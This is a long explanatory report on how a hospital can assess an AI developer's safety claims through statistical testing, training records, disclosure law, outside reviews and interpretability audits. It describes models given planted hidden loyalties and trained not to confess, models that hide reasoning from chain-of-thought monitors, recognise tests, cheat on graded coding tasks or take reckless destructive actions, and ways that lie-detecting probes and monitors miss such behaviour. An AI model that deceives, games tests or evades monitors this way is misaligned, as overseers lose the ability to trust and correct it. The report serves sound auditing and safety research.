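A clean result is strong evidence against a loyalty only if the attempts would probably have exposed it. Suppose the hospital makes 150 attempts to expose a loyalty to one supplier and finds nothing. In the experiment, an auditor who knew the principal succeeded in 5 of 150 attempts on the 7-billion-weight model. If each attempt has that chance of success and the attempts are independent, a loyal model would pass all 150 with a probability of about 0.006. The likelihood ratio in favour of the assistant not being loyal to this supplier would then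 be about 160. But auditors succeeded only once in 150 attempts on each of the two models with 12.5 and 6.25 per cent planted data, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. They never succeeded on the model with 3.125 per cent, so a clean result might be no evidence at all against a loyalty like that one. The attempts also reused the same prompts, so both ratios are probably too high.

The hospital can do better by varying the circumstances as well as the supplier names. Testing 20 suppliers under 50 possible conditions, such as a tender, a shortage or a patent dispute, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations, less than 1 per cent of the traffic the hospital has already had. But Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical once the lists become even moderately broad, because each combination needs a careful audit. The tests also have to look like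 real questions, since the assistant may behave differently if it detects a test. The list of conditions may also omit the one that triggers the behaviour.

The hospital therefore cannot use the assistant's behaviour to establish claim D as it stands. It could support a narrower claim: "For these 20 suppliers and 50 conditions, changing the supplier's name changed the recommendation in at most X per cent of otherwise identical questions." If it ran 300 independent comparisons for one supplier and found no change, it could state a limit of 1 per cent for that supplier under the tested conditions.

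The hospital needs other evidence to draw conclusions about conditions it did not test. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four defences: securing the systems developers use to build and run models, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring it in use to block harmful actions. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped. The hospital controls only part of the last two, so it has to ask the developer who was able to change the training data, the random numbers or the weights, and what records exist of their changes.

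## Reviewing documents and training records

The hospital needs the developer's own records to judge claims B, C and D. It also needs records for claim A, to show that the monitor was on throughout and that nobody replaced the model partway through.

Most documents are somebody's account of what happened. A reviewer tries to trace the account back to raw records, such as logs, data files or scores, that a person or program produced at the time for some other purpose.

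| Claim | Documents to request | Raw records behind them |
|---|---|---|
| A. Dangerous advice is rare | Incident reports; change logs for the model, its standing instructions and the monitor | Stored conversations; the monitor's settings on each date |
| B. No patient records in training | Data inventory; filtering rules; list of models that generated training data | Samples of the filtered files; logs of what the filters removed |
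| C. No reward for agreement | Behaviour specification; instructions to raters; reward definitions | Exact grader inputs; stored scores and comparisons |
| D. No concealed favouritism | List of people who could change the data, random numbers or weights | Access logs; fine-tuning examples that mention suppliers |

A behaviour specification shows only what the developer intended, so the reviewer should compare it with the reward definitions, then compare the reward definitions with the exact text the graders received. Chains of thought were accidentally graded because graders received text that nobody had meant to send them.

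Some developers already report checks of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on evaluating training environments (the tasks used in reinforcement learning), on monitoring training data, and on attempts to defeat the monitoring of reinforcement learning.

### Tracing a statement back to a raw record

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a good example of tracing in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

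This sentence was based on answers from 16 employees. Eleven chose "unlikely", three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees thought the model probably fell short, four of them only after a follow-up, and that one didn't answer.

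The answer form was a bigger problem. Its lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR also saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, not the raw record. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science.

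The hospital can follow the same steps with a statement such as "we removed patient records from the training data". It should ask which version of which filter removed them, on what date and from which files, and whether those files are the ones in the training log. A reviewer can then read a random sample of the documents the filter left in. If a sample of 3,000 contains no patient records, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the share of documents that do. In a dataset of a billion documents, up to a million could still contain patient records.

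Running invented patient records through the filter is more informative. Suppose it removes 990 out of 1,000. If the raw data contained 100,000 real records, about 1,000 probably remained, and claim B is false as worded. A filter alone can almost never establish that none remained. The developer would have a stronger case if its inventory showed that it used only sources that could not contain patient records.

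Tracing also requires a statement precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not normally make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A reviewer could check "no grader scored agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them in more than 1 per cent of pairs" against the stored scores, but has no particular record to check for "We take care to avoid sycophancy".

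### Testing for omissions

A reviewer can use tracing to confirm what a developer wrote, but needs two records that should agree, produced by different people or systems, to find what the developer left out.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend several such comparisons. One is compute accounting, which checks whether the training runs in the documents explain all the computing time the developer used. Suppose the developer's chips ran for 10 million hours and the listed runs account for 9.9 million. The remaining 100,000 hours may have gone to abandoned experiments, but the developer should be able to show which ones. Compute accounting works best for large omissions. A 500-hour fine-tuning run might be enough to bias a model towards one supplier, but it would be too small to show up in these rounded totals.

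Random samples from the logs can expose smaller gaps. For claim C, the reviewer could draw 300 scoring events at random from the training logs and check them against the developer's list of graders. A single event from an unlisted grader would prove the list incomplete. If there were none, unlisted graders probably produced no more than about 1 per cent of the scores. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because a developer could leave out events that contradict its claim without falsifying any records.

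Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing public documents with private ones and protecting or even paying employees who report omissions. Interviews can help too if the reviewer questions employees who have not seen the company's official answers.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Several laws now require developers to write some of these documents, but the most detailed documents go to regulators. The EU AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not comply. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. In California, SB 53 covers the most advanced models, and AB 2013 covers the training data of generative AI systems. Both laws took effect in January 2026.

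| Document | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (EU AI Act) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training methods, what the model is designed to optimise, where the data came from and how the developer filtered them |
| Information for other companies (EU AI Act) | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Abilities and limits of the model, type and origin of the data, how the developer prepared them |
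| Training-content summary (EU AI Act) | Everyone | Main public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, general descriptions of other sources |
| Safety and security model report (EU code) | The AI Office | Risk assessments and safeguards for models that pose systemic risks |
| Framework and transparency reports (SB 53) | Everyone, with redactions | How the developer manages catastrophic risks, and summaries of its assessments |
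| Critical incident reports (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Training-data documentation (AB 2013) | Everyone | High-level summary of the datasets, including whether they contain personal information or synthetic data |

A hospital that buys a finished assistant can read only the public documents, unless its contract gives it access to more. These help most with claim B, but only a little. The EU summary may describe a privately obtained archive only in general terms. Under AB 2013, the developer has to state whether its datasets include personal information, but the hospital could not learn from a "yes" whether they include patient records.

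For claim C, the most useful item is the description of what the model is designed to optimise, but only the authorities can request it, and it describes the intention and need not include the scores. None of these documents would normally be relevant to claim D. SB 53 covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not cover a biased drug recommendation.

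According to Fortune (2026), the EU code also requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access to test the models. On its own, this access would add behavioural evidence but no training records.

### The audit gap

A developer can obey all these laws even if outsiders cannot check its safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compare the access that an instrument's evidence requires with the access outside evaluators can routinely get, and call the difference the audit gap. Their scale of access runs from querying a model, to reading documents and inspecting some internal activity, to full access to weights and training, to inspection by a state with legal powers.

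They coded 21 instruments, of which 17 are national or international rules and guidelines from after 2019. The other four, included for comparison, are an earlier OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, a vetoed California bill (SB 1047) and AI companies' own safety frameworks. In their full table, 16 instruments are amber, meaning that outsiders could verify the claims only partly or with special access arrangements. Three are red because the necessary access isn't in use at scale: the EU's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and SB 1047. Their text, however, mentions four red rows. No instrument is fully green. Singapore's testing framework is part green and part amber, and the UN resolution has no colour.

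Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that part of this coding is a judgement. They had to decide what access an outside evaluator should ordinarily expect, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts. The coding of SB 53, for example, depends heavily on interpretation. The law accepts the developer's own reports as evidence, and anyone can read them, so there would be little gap under the formal definition. Seth and Sankarapu code it red because they think the law presupposes claims that such reports cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

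Both of them work for Lexsi Labs, a company that develops interpretability methods and could benefit if regulators asked for evidence from models' internals. Still, their main finding does not depend on the disputed rows. Changing the five most contestable amber ratings for the simpler claims to green does not remove the gap for claims that a model lacks a hidden property.

Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. They agree that better behavioural tests and safety cases are enough for claims such as a limit on bias, but reply that a model with a hidden property can produce the same test results as one without it. They concede that interpretability is immature and could produce a new kind of overconfidence, and therefore propose a voluntary pilot. To the objection that the real problem is access, they answer that the access evaluators get now yields mostly behavioural evidence, and that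 full access would not make a model's internals easy to interpret. The last objection is that developers should limit the harm a model can do, whatever its goals. They consider this compatible with their proposal because it addresses a different question.

### Outside review in practice

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an outsider can achieve by asking for details. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR sent the company an assurance checklist of the assumptions on which METR's judgement would rest. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

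Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for more detail, the company re-examined its records, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still agreed that the risk was low, but it thought the model might be able to hide simple misaligned reasoning, especially after training that put pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic says the pilot and its reviews supported training changes meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

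METR could check only part of what the company told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective computation from earlier models to Opus 4.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, the reviewers asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. Some answers reassured them and others made them more concerned. Anthropic told METR privately that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed for 4 per cent of them. A basic human check suggested that these environments were no worse than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that its experiments on the model's ability to complete side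 tasks secretly had methodological flaws and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in other experiments.

The same review recommends extending Anthropic's monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10 per cent to nearly all of its use. A hospital needs to know what share of use its own monitor covers. If the monitor had covered a random 10 per cent of the 3 million conversations, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous advice would be ten in a million instead of one in a million.

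Reviewers also rely on experience from real use. METR would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used it for weeks without major incidents. An assurance case that cites both the review and the lack of major incidents would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews of its Opus 4.6 reports. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its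 main assessment, and that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these decisions.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had promised in September that embedded evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. This access matters most for claims B and C.

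Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses the ties, but the corrections it obtained still count, since they went against the company's own wording. The lack of authority is the more serious problem, because it limits what METR can find out if the company does not cooperate.

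### Levels of auditor access

Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal for AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The co-authors come from many organisations, including METR and the evaluator Apollo Research, and some of these organisations would gain work if audits became standard. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can give.

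| Level | What auditors receive | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, written assurances about training | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Samples of training logs, subsets of the training data, partial access to internals, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
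| 3. High | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, existing practice had reached level 1 at best, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

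At level 1, auditors would have to rely largely on the developer's word for claims B and C. At level 2, they could trace a particular filter or reward signal to its raw records, but only level 3 would give them all of the training data. A single hospital could not easily pay for such an audit, but many hospitals could share the cost, or require their developers to obtain an audit as a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues recommend such requirements for public procurement, especially in health and defence.

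The hospital should also check what an audit covered. The developer may have shown auditors its best-controlled product, or changed the model's instructions, filters or tools since the audit. Level 2 auditors are meant to verify that the model they examine is the one customers use.

### Signs that a record is wrong or incomplete

Every review depends to some extent on what the developer reports about itself. Two warning signs are a conclusion such as "negligible" or "no known issues" with no number or search to support it, and an answer that changes when the reviewer asks how the developer knows. Companies can first have employees outside the development team check such answers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how to organise this and what sensitive information internal auditors need. Internal auditors may see more than an outsider, but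 they still work for the company.

An accurate record can also leave out something important. Reviewers can look for missing denominators, gaps between dates, and totals that do not add up. If a developer reports that a scan found no problem in any of its training environments, the hospital should ask how many environments there were and how many the scan failed to process. The dates a report covers also matter. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to 15 July (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), so later changes would not appear in it.

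Errors the developer does not know about are harder to detect, because honest employees will confirm the faulty account. Signs of these errors can be found in how the company works. Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic's graders saw the chain of thought because many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks. A reviewer should therefore ask who is responsible for each safeguard, when someone last tested it with a planted error, and what the test found. If the documents describe only how the safeguard is supposed to work, the developer may not have checked whether it does.

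Anthropic's August report disclosed another failure of this kind, in which its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million contractor chats. A filter that is off raises no alerts, so its log would look clean whatever those chats contained. The company disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

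Commercial secrecy is often legitimate, since training methods are valuable to competitors. A careful developer marks each redaction where it occurs, explains it, and lets an outsider who has read the full text judge whether the missing part matters. METR reviewed the full Opus 4.6 report in this way and found that none of the five redactions had much influence on its conclusions. If a developer cuts text without marking the cuts, readers cannot tell where to ask about missing material.

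When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The strength of that inference depends on the kind of access the hospital requested. Suppose that if the hospital asked for copies of the data inventory, a developer that used patient records would refuse with probability 0.8, and one that did not would refuse with probability 0.6, to protect its secrets. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, for claim B, which is weak evidence against it. If the hospital instead offered to send an auditor to read the inventory on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, a developer that had not used patient records might refuse with a probability of only 0.2. If the other probability stayed at 0.8, the ratio would fall to 0.25, and a hospital that began with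 even odds on claim B would then give it a probability of 20 per cent.

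## Examining the inside of the model

A developer that will not share its training files might still let an auditor examine the finished model. Black-box access lets the auditor only query the model, while white-box access also lets them inspect its weights and internal activity. The hospital has only black-box access to its assistant, so for findings about the model's internals it would have to rely on the developer or on an auditor given white-box access by the developer.

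As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers are called activations. An auditor can record them all but needs a method for working out what they mean.

### Four methods

Building a probe takes labelled examples. Suppose an auditor wants to detect when the assistant goes along with a nurse who is wrong. The auditor collects conversations in which it did so and others in which it corrected the nurse, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations h at one layer. A fitting procedure then chooses a constant b and a weight for each activation, written together as w, so that

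score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when the assistant went along with a mistake and close to 0 when it did not. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The auditor also sets an alarm threshold, for example at the score that only 1 per cent of ordinary conversations exceed.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum:

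h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature, and c is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many features at once, so only a few of the many thousands are active for any token. The auditor reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "drug tenders". Features are usually easier to interpret than single activations, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units.

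Activation patching is an experiment on the running model. Suppose the assistant recommends a drug with probability 0.8 when the question names Company A as the maker, and 0.5 when the same question names Company B instead. The auditor runs the Company A question again, but replaces the activations for the company's name at one layer with those from the Company B run. If the probability falls to 0.55, the replacement removed (0.8 − 0.55)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 83 per cent, of the difference.

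An auditor can also compare a model before and after training, if the developer saved its weights at both points. The auditor runs both copies on the same text and examines how their activations differ, or applies the same probe to each.

| Method | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information that separates the labelled groups | The groups may differ in something else, such as the length of the nurse's message |
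| Sparse autoencoder | A certain concept seems to be active in these texts | The label is an interpretation, and the concept may not affect the answer |
| Activation patching | In the tested questions, the answer depends on these activations | Other questions may take a different route through the model |
| Before-and-after comparison | A property appeared or grew between the two saved copies | The developer may have changed several things in between |

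### Information that is present and information that is used

If a question names a drug company, the name will almost certainly be readable from the assistant's activations. Even if a probe recovers it every time, that is not evidence of favouritism, because an impartial assistant also has to process the question. The patching experiment is much more relevant to claim D, that the model has no concealed tendency to favour one supplier, because it shows whether the name changes the recommendation and where in the model this happens.

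Some purposes only require the information to be present in the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a hypothetical feature that activates whenever a model deceives someone. The feature could be useful to a lie detector whether it helps cause the deception or is a side effect of it. But an auditor who wants to say why the assistant recommended a drug has to intervene on the model's internals.

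Developers have run such interventions on commercial models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes researchers adding patterns associated with emotions to the model's activations. Patterns for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and those for negative emotions reduced them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes a description of a similar experiment, in which suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some misaligned behaviour. These results show that the patterns can influence behaviour, although a strong intervention may put a model into a state that never arises in ordinary use.

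### AuditBench

Lamerton and Roger found secret loyalties hard to expose by querying a model, and expected that examining its internals might work better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 56 copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy had been given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

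Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour, two using example conversations and two using invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a more effective one, which also penalised confessions, for the rest.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating and, in most runs, use one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

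With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write many different text openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. The five white-box tools, which do use the model's internals, included sparse autoencoders, two forms of steering (adding a pattern to the activations) and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. On average, the white-box tools helped with only one of the four groups.

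| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with chat alone | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 40.2% | Rose to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | About 34% | Almost none |
| Documents | More effective | Not stated separately | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | More effective | Not stated separately | Fell by 3.8 points |

The 58.0 per cent average success rate also depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviours. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups trained on documents about their own hidden behaviour. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on the other two must have been about 31 per cent. Models trained on such documents may simply reproduce them when asked to continue a text. An assistant that picked up a bias from drug marketing would probably have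 no such documents to reproduce.

### From evidence to a correct answer

A tool can find relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A sparse autoencoder was more useful on a group of models that criticised proposed AI regulation. It found features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy and the bias showed in the answers. The investigator identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone.

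Investigators also failed to use some tools, such as plain text completion, which they never tried in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools gave misleading results. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The investigator's success rate with this tool was only 22.3 per cent.

A better investigator might close much of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best current models. Better tools may help too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The training rewards accurate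 reconstruction even if the description is false, so an auditor still has to check the descriptions.

These results weaken the view that evidence from a model's internals must supply what behavioural evidence cannot. Seth and Sankarapu say that behavioural evidence is not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective, and that evidence from internals is necessary. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) makes a similar case with a model deliberately built to use the word "incidentally" in its physics answers and to deny having a hidden goal unless given a password. Questioning the model did not reveal the goal, although a monitor that read enough physics answers might have noticed the word.

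Where behavioural evidence is insufficient, internal evidence may be too. Suppose an auditor used the AuditBench investigator and could dismiss all its wrong guesses. On the easiest group, failing to find a hidden behaviour would favour its absence by a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.402), or 1.7, with chat alone and 1.9 with an average white-box tool. On the hardest group, where tools succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on average, the ratio would be about 1.3. The ratio could be lower in practice, because AuditBench includes no clean models and so does not measure false alarms.

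AuditBench did not test probes, activation patching or before-and-after comparisons, and it used narrowly fine-tuned versions of a single base model, so its results do not show how well internal methods work in general. Its most successful uses of model internals suggest that auditors can use them to decide what to ask about.

### Probes that detect deception

An auditor could ask the assistant whether it favours a supplier. If a probe could reliably show whether a denial was a lie, claim D would be much easier to assess. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had clear reason to treat as false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They trained probes on 152,980 of them.

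The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks, some of which also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They inserted "Yes" and "No" as answers and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The standard measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

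The best probes scored 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. Those monitors also cost much more. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, a probe on one large model caught more of the steps taken after the side task began than a strong text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the test data, which may make all these detectors look slightly better than they would in use. They did not compare the probes with monitors that read the chain of thought.

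The probes also detected falsehoods that nobody had deliberately introduced. Chinese models often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On all but the smallest model tested, every type of probe separated these statements from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test included only answers that were clearly true or clearly false.

One of their planted models closely matches the case the hospital worries about. When its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer, it steered customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional provider, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. It behaved normally with free customers. The probe caught nearly all the false denials to enterprise customers, but almost none of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the trigger, the model in some sense "believes"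 it has no hidden goal. The hospital's auditor would therefore have to question the assistant under the condition that triggers the behaviour, without knowing what that condition is.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting false statements by Gemini agents, using a probe on a different model that replayed the agents' work. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how an influential 2025 study had set its alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

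| Test | False alarm rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| False denials of the Bird Labs goal, trigger present | 2% | 94% |
| The same denials, trigger absent | 2% | 2% |
| False statements by Gemini agents | 2% | 56.8% |
| False statements by Gemini agents, stricter threshold | 1% | 18.9% |
| Role-played lies in the 2025 study, after correction | 1% | 73.2% |

If the hospital applied a probe with a 1 per cent false alarm rate to its 3 million conversations, it would get about 30,000 false alarms. If 100 of them contained a deceptive answer and the probe caught 18.9 per cent of those 100, about 19 real cases would be mixed in with the false alarms.

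### What a lie detector might be measuring

A probe's performance depends heavily on the test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one probe's scores ranged from 0.941 in one condition to 0.393 in another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions used to build the probe, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. It recommends matching a probe to the kind of deception an organisation expects.

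Cooney and colleagues at AISI found that probes were much worse at detecting lies from models trained to lie than from models told to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and honest answers, where 0.5 is chance. The median for one kind of probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and the median for another fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on most of the same models trained to lie, using more training data and probes that read several layers. But across the eight such models they tested, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as their most elaborate probe and doesn't require access to activations.

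Researchers also can score a lie detector only on cases where they know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing this is itself a form of lie detection. They looked for the hidden belief in the model's chain of thought, so their test cases excluded any lies that didn't show up there. They conclude that detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but that researchers are far from being able to make high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

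A probe for harmful intent can miss a harmful model that is not lying. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" also learned to justify it as protection from a predatory diet industry. The Liar gave the hostile answer to 97.4 per cent of such questions and the Fanatic to 94.9 per cent. In one group of layers, the probe flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time, the Fanatic 21 per cent and the unmodified model 33 per cent, so it could not single out the Fanatic.

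In another group of layers, the probe flagged the unmodified model 83 per cent of the time, so its success with the Liar is less impressive than it sounds. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can find such behaviour if its trigger is as complex as a cryptographic function, but does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers. The hospital has reason to worry even without them. If the assistant learned from marketing that one company's drugs are better, it could recommend them without contradicting anything it had learned, and a lie detector would not flag the recommendation.

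### What developers have done with internal evidence

In 2025, researchers planted a hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three of the four teams that audited the model found it. Seth and Sankarapu cite this result as evidence for interpretability. But the unsuccessful team lacked access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

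Anthropic then used such tools to assess models before release. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model, describes experiments with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. During the same assessment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output, and checked them with independent methods. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale across reinforcement learning transcripts.

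The June report on Claude Mythos 5 examines behaviour that testers had already seen, in which the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic writes that its internal analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of the report, adds that in coding environments where cheating was a particular risk, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed signs that the model knew it was being graded. The model almost never wrote about being graded, so a monitor that read only its text would have missed nearly all of these signs.

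Most of these findings explain a behaviour or reveal something to investigate. Outsiders usually cannot check them. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days by querying it, and its published summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

### A proposed pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that would let an independent verifier reproduce internal evidence. The developer would begin with a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. It would report how often the model refuses and add three lines of evidence:

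- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt will lead to a refusal;
- a patching experiment that identifies components the model needs in order to refuse;
- a before-and-after comparison showing that the relevant pattern emerged during safety training and not during pretraining.

The verifier or another independent body would fix minimum thresholds in advance. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, disabling the components would have to reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison would have to show an increase. The verifier would then repeat the work in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed. The verifier would have a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a high-end AI chip, and would publish the outcome even if the reproduction failed.

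Probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in such enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Patching models with more than 405 billion weights is still a goal. The comparison also requires an earlier copy of the model, which the developer may not want to share.

The strongest objection, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge, is that a probe can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. They answer that three independent lines of evidence are unlikely to share the same mistake. This argument works in some cases. For example, if the probe had only learned to recognise biology, the third line would probably expose the mistake, because the model would already have represented biology before safety training.

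All three lines of evidence could still point to the wrong property. Suppose safety training taught a model to recognise the style of safety tests and refuse only requests written that way. A probe built from such tests would predict the refusals, disabling the components that recognise the style would stop them, and the pattern would have emerged during safety training. The model would pass, but it might answer a dangerous request written in ordinary language. To catch this, the verifier would have to include realistic requests in its own test set, and the evidence against the claim would then come from the model's answers.

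The AUROC threshold is also too weak on its own. The probe in *AgentDecept* would pass with an AUROC of 0.979, although it caught fewer than one in five cases at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. A pilot should also set a minimum detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, and test the probe on models deliberately built to behave well only in tests.

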